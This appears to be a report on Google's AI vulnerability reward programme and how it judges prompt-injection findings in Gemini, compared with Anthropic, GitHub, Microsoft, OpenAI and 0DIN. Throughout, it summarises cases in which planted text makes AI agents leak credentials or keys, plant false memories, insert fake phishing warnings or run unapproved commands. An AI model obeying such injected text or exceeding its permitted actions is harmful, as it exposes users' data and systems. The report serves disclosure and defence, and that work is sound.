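PromptArmor may have given up too early. In the text that Mindgard copied from the page, Google stated that the known issues did not cover Antigravity's browser agent, which sent out the credentials. Willison understood the page to cover attacks through the browser agent, so PromptArmor would not have been alone in reading it that way. Filing a report in such a case takes little effort, and the worst likely outcome is a form reply. Saving a dated copy of the list beforehand, as Mindgard evidently did, also makes sense because Google may change the wording while the report is open.

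### What the 2025 categories settle

The AI VRP's categories would settle some of these disputes. The table shows how Google would likely judge each report under those categories.

| Finding | Nearest category | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer's password warning | Phishing enablement | Still disputed, probably no reward |
| Rehberger's planted memory | Context manipulation | Up to $5,000, if the user's reply is not significant interaction |
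| FireTail's false meeting details | None that clearly fits | Probably no reward |
| PromptArmor's stolen credentials | Sensitive data exfiltration | Depends on whether the known-issues list covers the browser agent |
| Mindgard's permanent backdoor | Rogue actions | Depends on whether Google counts it as known |

The clearest improvement is in how Google judges changes to Gemini's memory. Rehberger had to persuade Google that a false memory of the user's age mattered, but under the current rules a lasting change to memory is a harm in itself. Two months before the launch, Nassi and colleagues had similarly listed permanent memory poisoning as a separate class of threat.

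The user's reply is still a point of dispute, because Google requires context manipulation to work without significant interaction. However, SafeBreach (2026) also planted memories by getting the user to say "yes", with the real question hidden in a foreign language or in a link that Gemini's voice assistant did not read aloud, and Google treated this as a flaw to fix. Google would now find it difficult to argue that relying on a user's spoken "yes" makes this kind of attack too unlikely to matter.

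The Antigravity disputes were about Google's exclusion for known issues, not about how to categorize the harms. Stealing credentials and installing a backdoor are serious harms on any list, but the exclusion applies before the panel considers severity. A new reward table cannot settle that kind of dispute, though narrower entries on the known-issues page could.

False text in a trusted summary still has no obvious category. Phishing enablement comes closest, but it requires an attacker to inject HTML into a Google site, whereas HiddenLayer and FireTail injected text into Gemini's answers. HiddenLayer's Slides attack meets more of the conditions than its email attack. The instruction stays in the speaker notes, and Gemini tries to summarise a presentation as soon as someone opens it, so the same false summary could reach everyone with access to the file. A researcher who replaced the poem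 with a convincing password warning could argue that the content persists, reaches other users and carries no notice that an outsider wrote it. The panel would then have to decide whether plain text from Gemini can count as phishing, as the same words on a web page would.

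## Contesting a verdict and publishing the finding

A researcher who disagrees with a verdict replies on the original report, and Google asks people not to open a second one about the same issue. Google's rules provide no separate appeals body, so the researcher has to persuade the people who made the decision.

### Asking Google to look again

The panel is willing to reconsider an amount if it learns something new, so a researcher who only repeats that the flaw is serious is unlikely to get far. The most useful reply depends on the reason for the refusal:

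| Google's reason | Reply most likely to help |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | A Google document or setting that promises the opposite |
| Too little impact | A demonstration that the same injection can cause a listed harm |
| Already known | A clear difference from the published issue, such as an attack that works with a protection switched on |
| Could not reproduce | The success rate, the date, the model version and a recording |
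| Duplicate | Usually nothing, unless the earlier report describes a different flaw |

For a report about a false summary, probably only the second reply can change the outcome from no reward to a large one. The researcher can test whether the same hidden text also makes Gemini save a memory, change a calendar or send data out of a test account. If it does none of these, another message to the panel is unlikely to help.

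Researchers can also point to how other companies handled the same attack, as FireTail did with invisible text. This can show that a fix is practical, but it is weaker evidence of what Google should pay, because companies reward similar findings very differently.

### One technique, three prices

The closest comparison is a group of attacks called Comment and Control. Programmers use GitHub to store code and discuss changes to it. A project there can run an AI agent automatically whenever someone files an issue or proposes a change. The agent reads what that person wrote, and it often has access to the project's secret keys. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed that a stranger's text could make such an agent publish the keys on GitHub, where the stranger could collect them.

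Aonan Guan first found the problem in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same approach on GitHub's Copilot Agent and Google's Gemini CLI Action, which connects a command-line version of Gemini to GitHub. All three companies paid bounties. The dates come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*.

| Company | Reported | Paid | Reward | Company's view |
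|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | $100 | Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.4 |
| Google | 29 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | $1,337 | Valid; no score reported |
| GitHub | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | $500 | A known limitation of the design |

The size of a bounty doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw's severity. Anthropic paid the least of the three companies, but it rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10. It raised the score from 9.3 after confirming that the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

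*Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* mentions that Anthropic's bounty treats flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety, which may explain the $100. Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". A CVSS score measures how bad an attack is where it works, not how many projects are exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, so the attack on Anthropic's tool needed a project with looser settings. Anthropic hasn't said whether this affected the amount.

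GitHub paid $500, more as thanks than as a price for the bug. It had first closed the report, saying that the issue was known and that it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with part of Copilot's own code, a filter meant to keep secret keys away from the commands the agent runs. The filter showed that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but still called the problem an architectural limitation. The attack also required the victim to assign the stranger's issue to Copilot, whereas the other two agents could start by themselves.

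Google's $1,337 reward is hard to interpret because the same figure appears in three boxes of the old Abuse VRP grid and elsewhere in Google's reward tables. Guan filed the report three weeks after the AI VRP opened but identifies it only as a Google VRP report, so it isn't clear which table the panel used. Even for its lowest tier of products, the AI VRP offers up to $10,000 for leaking sensitive data, so by that standard the reward was small for stolen keys.

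A researcher arguing with Google could therefore cite Anthropic's 9.4 rating as evidence that stolen keys matter. The three payments wouldn't help much. Guan's reply to GitHub is a better model because it answered the company's stated reason with the company's own code.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI pay for

Microsoft has run a bounty for its Copilot assistant since October 2023. In the version it revised in November 2024, the reward depended on the flaw's severity and the quality of the report:

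| Report quality | Critical flaw | Important flaw | Moderate or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $30,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Medium | $20,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Low | $12,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

Microsoft paid the same amounts for all three types of flaw it listed, whereas Google's amounts depend first on the type of harm. Microsoft paid two and a half times as much for the best reports of a critical flaw as for the poorest, close to the threefold difference under the rules for Google's main programme. Microsoft paid no more for a poor report of a critical flaw than for an excellent report of a less serious one.

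Microsoft's bounty rules covered nearly the same prompt injection attacks as Google's. They excluded attacks that affect only the attacker and answers that are merely wrong or offensive. They also excluded types of flaw for which Microsoft was "actively investigating broad mitigations". Read broadly, that exclusion could cover almost any prompt injection, much like Google's list of known issues for Antigravity. Microsoft was more generous than Google with duplicate reports, and might pay something for one that contained new information.

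OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety and abuse problems on 25 March 2026. The program accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text takes control of a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those producing dangerous biological information. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, well below the other two companies' maximum.

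OpenAI also requires an attack of this kind to work at least 50% of the time. Google has published no such threshold. With a fixed threshold, researchers know what they have to prove, but an injection that works one time in five would be excluded even if the attacker could send it to thousands of people. The threshold is also hard to apply to attacks with success rates near 50%. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will succeed fewer than five times in ten attempts about 38% of the time. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts its staff make.

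### When a researcher can publish

Researchers have never lost a reward for publishing a finding after it was fixed. When Google opened its web bounty in 2010, it answered "Yes, absolutely!" to the question of whether researchers who did this still qualified.

Publishing before a fix is riskier. In the main programme's rules, Google asks for "reasonable advance notice" but doesn't specify a number of days. It sets much more exact deadlines for flaws that its own staff find in other companies' products. Google publishes the details of those flaws after 90 days, or sooner if the company releases a fix. It waits up to 14 days longer if the company has scheduled a patch for that period, and supports publication after seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Google invites other researchers to copy this policy and "expects to be held to the same standard".

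A researcher who gives Google 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it is following Google's own advice. But the reward rules let Google decide whether to pay someone who then publishes a flaw that is still unfixed. It makes sense to tell Google the planned date early and ask whether publishing then would affect the reward.

Google's evidence for deadlines comes from Project Zero, its team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that by July 2019, companies had fixed 1,629 of the team's findings within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch, so companies met the deadline in 96.9% of cases. The team had no control group without a deadline, but its researchers had tried other policies before and found that companies responded less well.

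Those figures may not apply to prompt injection, where Google can quickly block one version of an attack without fixing the underlying weakness. The Gemini cases fit a 90-day period only roughly. Google confirmed its defence against SafeBreach's notification attacks 89 days after the report, but Noma published GeminiJack almost six months after reporting it.

The position is less clear when Google declines a report. The main programme's rules don't forbid publishing one, and both HiddenLayer and FireTail did so. Declined reports can't appear on Google's Bug Hunters site, though, because only reports marked "Fixed" are eligible, and even those appear only if the researcher requests publication and Google agrees. By contrast, Google automatically publishes every fixed Chrome report after 14 weeks. The Bug Hunters site therefore shows flaws that Google accepted and fixed, but not the reports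 it declined.

Google may reopen a rejected report, as it did with Mindgard's, and start working on a flaw it had refused to fix. A researcher who still hopes for a reward is therefore better off settling the dispute with Google before publishing. It is also better to leave out the exact text of an injection that still works, since readers can judge the finding from the injection's effects.

Researchers can face stricter limits elsewhere. Anthropic and GitHub received Guan's reports through HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, and GitHub initially marked the report it received "Informative". binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a post critical of such platforms, quotes HackerOne's guidance that a report stays private if the company doesn't respond to a request to publish it. The post also quotes HackerOne's answer of "No", in a discussion of invitation-only programmes,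 to whether researchers can publish an "Informative" report without checking first.

### When Google issues a public notice

A CVE is a public identifier for a single vulnerability. Companies use the CVE list to check whether they are running affected software, and security scanners can do this automatically. Google says it will issue a CVE for any valid vulnerability in a product for which it assigns CVEs, if the researcher requests one.

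In its Cloud VRP rules, Google makes a firmer commitment to assign CVEs to critical flaws, and researchers cannot opt out. This applies even when customers have nothing to install, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Google marks these entries "exclusively-hosted-service" to show that the flaw existed only on its own servers.

Google sometimes goes further than this. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its hosted generative AI platform list two flaws that Google rated medium. Both have CVEs, and neither requires customers to do anything. One sent some responses from other companies' models to the wrong recipients. The other let someone inside a protected network smuggle data out in the web address of a media file. The second flaw resembles the leaks through image addresses in Bard and GeminiJack, but it was not a prompt injection because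 the attacker wrote the request directly.

The Cloud commitment doesn't cover Gemini in Gmail and Docs, so a researcher who finds a critical flaw there would have to request a CVE under the general policy.

GeminiJack, a flaw in a Google Cloud product, resembles EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both let attackers use planted text to leak a company's data without the victim clicking anything, and both companies fixed the flaws on their own servers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a public CVE with a CVSS score of 9.3. Google's bulletins for its generative AI platform don't list GeminiJack, though Google could have recorded it under another product. This doesn't show that Microsoft is consistently more open. According to The Next Web, its subsidiary GitHub issued no CVE for the Copilot flaw that Guan reported.

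### A 10.0 for Gemini CLI

Programmers run Gemini CLI on computers they control, so Google can't repair every copy itself. On 24 April 2026 Google published an advisory, reproduced in GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), about two problems that affected the tool when it ran unattended.

The first flaw was that Gemini CLI trusted the settings files in any project it opened. A stranger could add a malicious settings file to a proposed change and run code on the machine that checked the change. The second flaw was in a mode where Gemini CLI acts without asking permission. Users could list the few commands it was allowed to run, but in this mode it ignored the details of the list, so an injected instruction could make it run commands the user hadn't allowed.

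Google Cloud assigned the flaw CVE-2026-12537 and published the record two months later, on 24 June 2026, with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, according to the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The flaw affected Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and its GitHub Action before version 0.1.22. An assessment attached to the record the same day listed no known exploitation.

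The CVE record for this 10.0 describes only the malicious settings file, which does harm without manipulating the model, so the score doesn't really measure prompt injection. The injection appears only in the advisory, and Google's fix for it was to make the software enforce the user's list of commands.

The score is also uncertain. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 10.0 under version 4 of CVSS but 7.8 under version 3. The difference between versions can't fully explain this gap, because the April advisory also gave 10.0 under version 3.1. Scoring still requires judgement despite the published formula, because two analysts can answer the scoring questions differently for the same flaw.

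Google's notice was useful because users had to act. The GitHub Action downloads the latest Gemini CLI by default, but anyone who had chosen a fixed version needed to upgrade. Everyone who ran Gemini CLI automatically also had to review their settings, and Google warned that some setups might stop working without an obvious error.

### The users nobody told

Guan mainly objected that the companies paid for the Comment and Control flaws without warning their users. None of the three had issued a CVE or an advisory when Guan published on 15 April 2026. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan was certain some people were still using a vulnerable version. Programmers often pin software to one version to keep an unexpected update from breaking or compromising a project, so some of the more careful users may have missed the fixes.

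The usual argument against publishing a notice is that a fix on the company's own servers protects everyone at once. Customers would then be reading about a problem that no longer exists, and attackers could learn how to look for similar ones. This argument is reasonable for Gemini in Gmail, where users can't keep an old version, but it doesn't work for a tool that people install and can pin to an old version.

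The fixes didn't remove the need for a warning either. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* cites Guan as saying that Google added protective instructions to Gemini's prompt but left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked one command used in the attack. Guan believed a modified attack would still work against Anthropic's tool, but had not attempted a full bypass. Even users with the newest version could therefore have benefited from advice to remove tools and keys their agents didn't need. Anthropic added security advice to its documentation, but people who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread it.

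Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI nine days after Guan's post. The advisory credits other researchers and describes different flaws, so it wasn't a late notice of Guan's finding. Still, it gave users of the same tool a reason to upgrade and check their settings.

There is also a case for announcing some fixes to hosted services, because a company may want to know whether it lost data before the fix. In September 2025, Google Cloud published a bulletin about flaws in Looker Studio, its hosted tool for charts and reports, that an outside researcher had reported through the VRP. Customers had nothing to install, but they learned that outsiders could have reached their data and that Google had found no evidence of anyone doing so. Customers affected by GeminiJack would have had the same reason to want a notice.

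Assigning a CVE to every injection route would be excessive. Google could reasonably reserve CVEs for attacks that reach private data or run code, and leave the rest unannounced.

### What publication achieves

Publishing a finding seems to be a poor way to change Google's mind about false text. FireTail's finding was widely covered, but Google still does not appear to have announced a fix. HiddenLayer's also had little visible effect. Mindgard got a better result, but Google had already reopened its report four days before publication, in response to a private argument about the list of known issues.

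Google had most of its defences against the most serious attacks on Gemini in place before researchers described the attacks publicly. By then it had fixed the flaws behind GeminiJack, Miggo's calendar leak and SafeBreach's notification attacks. The expectation of publication may have influenced how quickly Google acted. The articles mainly served to inform users and other researchers.

Publishing a finding alerts programmers to the risk, so a project that uses an AI agent on GitHub can restrict the agent's permissions without waiting for Google. Other researchers can then check whether a fix works and test similar products. Publication also makes it possible to compare Google's verdicts, since most of the evidence about how it judges declined reports comes from researchers who published its replies.

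Many accounts of attacks on Gemini come from security companies, which gain customers and attention from a frightening finding. Other companies then repeat the finding. grith's *They Hacked Claude, Gemini, and Copilot (And No One Told You)* (2026) opens with an invitation to register for the company's forthcoming security product. Kelly (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Prompt Injection*, uses the same finding to promote "runtime enforcement", and wrongly claims that a single pull request title hijacked all three agents simultaneously. Guan used different text in different places for each agent, and reported the Copilot attack more than three months after the other two.

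A finding can be true even if the company that published it had a commercial motive. Google confirmed several of these attacks, and independent researchers with no product to promote, such as Rehberger, have reported similar ones. But the motive is a reason to check whether a company's warnings go beyond what it demonstrated. FireTail's warning about automated data theft went well beyond its tests, while Mindgard's warning about ransomware did not. Google also has commercial reasons to describe an attack as theoretical or a behaviour as intended, so its replies need the same scrutiny.

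## How the payout rules steer research

In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bounty programme. The bugs reported afterwards are the best evidence of how researchers respond to money. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares bugs reported before and after the change. Wang, Banchio and their four colleagues all worked at Google Research and used the company's internal records, so outsiders can't check the data.

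### What happened when Google paid more

Google raised the maximum reward for a flaw in its most sensitive domains, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least important products, Tier 3, stayed the same. Until then, Google had barely changed the programme's rewards since 2013.

Google's change to its rewards suited an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a known change. Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024 to the main programme and the Cloud VRP, which split off from it in October 2024. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from the Abuse VRP and the open-source VRP, where Google had not changed the rewards. They stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools and reward increases at other companies made 2025 much harder to interpret.

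The average number of bugs a month rose from 35.4 to 48.3, an increase of about 13, or 37%. But the number might have been rising already, so the team also fitted this equation:

bugs in a month = a + bT + cD + dDT + error

T is the number of months since July 2024, negative for earlier months. D is 0 before the increase and 1 from July onwards. The coefficient c is the sudden jump in July, and d is any change in the trend. For all bugs together, the estimated jump was about 10 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The estimated trend became less steep, but that result was also too uncertain to mean much. Another test showed that two separate lines fitted the data better than a single line. Something probably changed around July, but these results are weak evidence that the higher rewards caused the overall rise.

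The results are clearer for valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues defined these in three ways: by the target's importance (its tier), by the attack's severity, and by whether Google's reviewers had marked the report as exceptional ("high merit").

| Type of bug | Extra bugs a month | Estimated jump in July 2024 | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 10.1 (p = 0.27) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
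| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 6.3 (p = 0.42) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 3.2 | 4.0 (p = 0.07) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 3.0 | 2.3 (p = 0.03) | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an estimated jump at least this large if there were no real jump. Only the Tier 0 result is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the team called it their closest thing to causal evidence.

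Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. High-merit bugs rose from 1.50 a month to 4.67, or 211%. The average reward for these bugs rose from $5,063.82 to $13,016.69, or 157%. Dividing 211 by 157 gives an elasticity of 1.34, so a 10% rise in the average reward went with about 13% more high-merit bugs.

The interval around that figure is wide because the counts are small, with 27 bugs over 18 months (1.50 a month) and 28 over six months (4.67 a month). A few unusually good reports could have changed the result a lot.

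Wang and colleagues concluded that researchers responded much more strongly to higher rewards for high-value bugs. That holds for tier and merit, but not really for severity, where the elasticity of 0.24 is almost the same as for all bugs. Paying more seems to have brought Google better reports about more important targets, but it is less clear that it brought a much larger share of dangerous attacks.

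The elasticities also depend on the rewards Google paid, which can change even when the rules don't. In the comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76% although Google had not changed the reward tables. Some of the increase in the main programme might likewise reflect what researchers happened to find.

The launch of the Cloud VRP could also have affected the totals, since it brought its own publicity. When the team excluded all Cloud bugs from the count, the overall increase disappeared, but those in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. This check also had a problem, because in December 2024 Google offered a few of its best researchers a large grant, which drew them away from ordinary bug hunting.

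### Who found the extra bugs

Researchers who had already taken part in the programme found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after the increase. They probably could have found such bugs before but had not thought it worth the effort. The share of medium-severity bugs fell, so some effort may have shifted from ordinary targets to valuable ones.

Newcomers contributed as well. The number joining each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were very productive. None of the most productive newcomers had moved over from another Google programme. They may have come from other companies' bounties, but the team had no data on this.

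Wang and colleagues explained the pattern by distinguishing professional researchers, who treat bounties as a major source of income, from people who come across a bug while using a product. Someone who notices Gemini behaving oddly will probably report it for $500 or not at all, and offering $5,000 won't make them notice more bugs. A professional choosing between Gemini and another company's assistant has much more reason to compare the rewards.

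### Why the study doesn't settle the question for AI

Google handled AI reports under the Abuse VRP throughout this period. The July 2024 reward increase didn't apply to them, so they were in the comparison group. The study therefore doesn't measure how AI researchers respond to higher rewards.

Indirect evidence suggests that tripling the rewards for conventional flaws didn't draw many people away from abuse and AI reports. The team found no significant change in the comparison programmes after July 2024, and hardly any researchers moved between programmes. Google's experts attribute the lack of movement to the different kinds of software involved.

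The 2025 data, which the team kept out of the main analysis, suggest that a new and interesting target can attract excellent reports without higher rewards. High-merit bugs increased in the comparison programmes too, and most of the extra ones concerned AI products that Google had added to the Abuse VRP, where posted rewards had stayed much the same since 2022.

The elasticities are little help in predicting how the AI VRP's rewards affect the number of reports, because the predictions vary too widely and nobody outside Google knows how much the average AI reward rose. The program's top reward of $20,000 is 50% higher than the old maximum of $13,337. If average rewards also rose by 50%, the elasticity for all bugs would predict about 10% more reports, while the one for high-merit bugs would predict 67% more.

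### What Google has paid for AI reports

Google received over 150 AI reports in the first year after it published its criteria, and paid over $55,000 for them. It also held a live hacking event for products built on language models, where researchers earned more than $87,000 for 35 reports. These events, called bugSWAT, are by invitation only. Google held four more in 2025, including one in Tokyo that was the first dedicated to AI.

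| Source of reports | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of AI criteria | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
| First event for language model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,490 |
| Tokyo, April 2025 (AI) | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, June 2025 (Cloud) | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
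| Mexico City, October 2025 (AI, Android, Cloud and others) | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

The average report at the Tokyo event earned about 15 times as much as an ordinary report in the first year. This does not mean that live events make researchers 15 times more productive, or that Google had started to value AI flaws 15 times more highly.

The counts aren't directly comparable because heise describes the Tokyo reports as valid, whereas the first-year figure covers all the reports Google received. Google said one in six of those, or about 25, led to key improvements. If only those had earned money, the average payout would have been about $2,200, close to the average at the first live event.

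The other problem is that the events select for skilled researchers. SecurityWeek reported that 38 "top bug hunters" took part in the Mexico City event. Such researchers would probably file better reports from home too. Google also chooses the targets, and its engineers are there to answer questions. Wang and colleagues excluded all bugs from events and grants because these often involved top researchers, and they wanted to measure the effect on everyone. To measure what the events add, Google would have to compare invited researchers with equally good ones it hadn't invited, and it has published no such comparison.

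A few people can also earn much of an event's total payout. The write-up by Carta's team has $50,000 in its title, and Google lists it among the first event's results. If all of that money came from the event, the team earned more than half of the $87,000 total.

The averages for Las Vegas and Mexico City are close to the one for Tokyo, although neither event was only about AI. This suggests that the high figure for Tokyo has more to do with live events than with prompt injection.

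Events matter more for AI than for Google's other products. The four events of 2025 accounted for about 17% of the $17.1 million that Google paid researchers that year, but the Tokyo event alone accounted for about 45% of the AI rewards. Researchers without an invitation were therefore competing for much less than the annual AI total.

### Reconciling the totals

SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes all of the roughly $890,000 that Google paid for AI flaws that year to the AI VRP. heise reports that $390,000 of that was paid after the October launch, while TechRadar gives $350,000 for the same period.

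These figures are hard to square with the one Google gave at the launch. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote on 6 October 2025 that Google had paid "over $430,000" for AI issues so far. The first year, the first live event and Tokyo already add up to $542,000. Working back from the annual total gives an even larger sum:

- The annual total minus payments since the launch leaves $500,000 to $540,000 for 2025 before the launch.
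- Adding the $142,000 from the first year and the first event gives $642,000 to $682,000.

Both of these sums are technically "over $430,000", but nobody would normally describe them that way. Leaving out one of the live events, or everything before 2025, doesn't produce $430,000 either. Google may have used an old figure, or counted only the rewards it had finished processing. Event totals do grow afterwards. The Mexico City total was $458,000 when SecurityWeek first reported it and $566,000 in Google's annual review. The $890,000 is the safer figure for 2025 because Google published it after the year ended.

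By the same numbers, payouts appear to have surged after the AI VRP opened. If the annual total includes everything paid for Tokyo, Google paid $100,000 to $140,000 for other AI reports between January and the launch, or about $11,000 to $15,000 a month. After the launch it paid more than $120,000 a month. But the launch coincided with the Mexico City event, which included AI targets, and the new programme got a lot of publicity. Google may also have paid for some older reports in those months. The higher rewards probably helped, but the totals can't show how much.

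### What the rules should encourage

An injection that merely changes Gemini's answer earns nothing, while one that leaks data or takes an action can earn $15,000 or $20,000. A researcher who cares only about money therefore has reason to either develop an injection into a complete attack or abandon it. The rules should lead to more reports of complete attacks and fewer reports of techniques alone.

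Published findings fit the first half of this prediction. The attacks by Noma, Miggo and SafeBreach all ended with a leak or an action. However, most of this work predates the AI VRP, and Rehberger reported the Bard leak in September 2023, a month before Google had any AI criteria. Security researchers like to show real damage because it persuades people, whatever the bounty. Only Google could properly test the prediction, by comparing the share of reports in each category before and after October 2025.

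The rules seem to discourage reporting techniques to Google more than studying them. FireTail received no payment for its invisible-text technique, then published a related one three months later. PromptArmor published its Antigravity attack without reporting it privately. In both cases other people learned about the weakness, but Google got less of the advance notice that a bounty is supposed to buy.

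Paying only for finished attacks also gives researchers a reason to delay their reports. Google paid nothing for Rehberger's early warning about the image leak in Colab. A researcher who had waited until Gemini could read notebooks there might have earned a reward for the same weakness. It isn't known whether anyone holds findings back this way, since someone who did would have little reason to announce it. Google could weaken the incentive by paying a small amount for early warnings that lead to a fix.

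The rules should also draw researchers towards flagship products such as Gmail and the Gemini app. This effect is probably weak for data leaks, since reports of them can earn as much in standard products, and somewhat stronger for rogue actions.

The published findings don't fit this prediction well. Many of the best-known ones since October 2025 concern two programming tools, Antigravity and the Gemini tool for GitHub. A coding agent can already run commands and often has access to secret keys, so an injection needs fewer steps to do harm. Rewards can't explain much of the interest in Antigravity, because Google had put the most obvious attacks on its list of known issues. Researchers may still be sending Google many private reports about Gmail, but the public findings give no sign that the product tiers steer much of the work.

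### Other buyers and other motives

Like Google, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pays for flaws in Gemini. Its bounty, 0DIN, covers other companies' AI products. Mozilla's launch announcement, *0Din* (2024), listed jailbreaks and prompt injection among the flaws it would reward, so a researcher could in principle earn money for a technique that Google would decline.

One such finding became public in July 2025, when *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described how a researcher had used hidden text in an email to make Gemini add a fake security warning to its summary. 0DIN rated the risk moderate, because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each victim would still have to act on the warning. Google had told HiddenLayer the year before that a very similar result was intended behaviour. Figueroa doesn't explain why the researcher chose 0DIN or how much they earned, but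 anyone who had read HiddenLayer's account would have had little reason to expect money from Google.

The finding got Google's attention anyway. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that Google had seen no evidence of attackers using the method and planned to build more defences into Gemini later that year. Google had already published those plans in a blog post, so the finding probably didn't prompt them.

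0DIN has since moved closer to Google's position. Its terms from October 2026 require a flaw in an AI application to start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorised action, such as reading data, changing it or running code. 0DIN still pays for jailbreaks of the model itself, generally up to $5,000 for one it rates as high severity. The terms also have a category for reliably feeding misleading data into what a model reads or produces, which might cover a false email summary. But 0DIN's *Program Scope* marks prompt injection as "N/A" for Gemini in Workspace, which probably means 0DIN would no longer pay for the 2025 finding as an application flaw.

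The two programmes therefore attract different work. 0DIN offers $1,000 to $5,000 for leaking data through an application and Google offers up to $15,000, so a researcher with a working leak would normally do better to report it to Google. A researcher with a good jailbreak has a reason to choose 0DIN.

Researchers usually have to choose between Google and 0DIN before reporting anything. 0DIN accepts only original, unreported findings, and Google typically withholds a reward from anyone who sells a flaw through a broker. A researcher who tries Google first and is refused may find that 0DIN won't take the report either. 0DIN reduces the risk by inviting researchers to send a short summary first. It promises to tell them within three business days whether the finding is in scope and the likely range of the reward. Researchers who report to Google generally have to finish the whole report before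 they learn these things.

Google may still learn of a flaw that a researcher sells to 0DIN. After agreeing terms with the researcher, 0DIN tries to notify the affected company and gives it up to 120 days to fix an application flaw before publication. 0DIN keeps flaws in a model private until it judges that they no longer matter much for mainstream models.

Security companies have a different motive, publicity. A week after Figueroa's post, Melo (2025) published a follow-up, *Phishing for Gemini*, on the website of Pangea, which sells AI security products, promising that there was "more to it". For a company like this, the attention may well be worth more than any likely bounty, so it can study false summaries that Google won't pay for, as HiddenLayer and FireTail did.

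### When reviewers run out of time

Rewards also attract reports that don't deserve them. Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google never lead to a confirmed bug and the vast majority of new researchers never find one. This was already true in 2024, when writing a believable report still took some effort.

AI tools have made bug reports very cheap to produce. Suppose someone spends $100 to generate 1,000 reports and one of them earns $500, for a profit of $400. If an engineer needs half an hour to reject each of the others, Google has spent about 500 hours to find one modest bug. A reward table does almost nothing to discourage this, because senders face no penalty for rejected reports.

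Google's open-source programme shows how this can end. According to heise, it received only 192 reports in 2025, fewer than four a week, and 62 of them earned a reward. In March 2026, Google began demanding stronger proof for some reports and stopped rewarding some flaws in less important projects, according to Keverenge. These changes evidently weren't enough to prevent the October suspension. Markovic reports that the rules page no longer lists any amounts for product vulnerabilities, even in flagship projects. Rewards in the programme had ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault.

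Other bounties had the same trouble. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March. Most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. The data transfer tool curl suspended its paid bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April.

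SecurityWeek reported that Google cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their previous level and was phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions. Google kept the reward of up to $250,000 for a complete attack. These changes make sense if AI tools mostly find the easier bugs, although Google partly reversed the cuts in October. The 2024 results also offer some support, since the total number of bugs depended only weakly on rewards. But researchers may respond differently to a cut than to an increase, particularly if they feel that Google has treated them unfairly.

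The AI VRP stayed open in October. Google has published no figures on automated submissions to the program, so it isn't clear whether the problem has spread there.

Prompt injection reports may be somewhat harder to fake. A tool can invent a flaw from public source code without running anything, but a good report about Gemini includes a record of private data arriving on the attacker's server. An engineer can check that fairly quickly by repeating the attack. Requiring a demonstrated harm therefore saves Google's reviewers time, whether or not it is a good way to define a vulnerability.

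A bad report is hard to rule out, because an attack that fails when an engineer tries it may still be real and work only some of the time. AI agents can also generate and test thousands of variations on an injection, and some of those will work. Google would then have to decide how many are the same attack. Asking for a short summary first, as 0DIN does, would help honest researchers avoid wasted work, but an automated sender could produce 1,000 summaries as easily as 1,000 reports.
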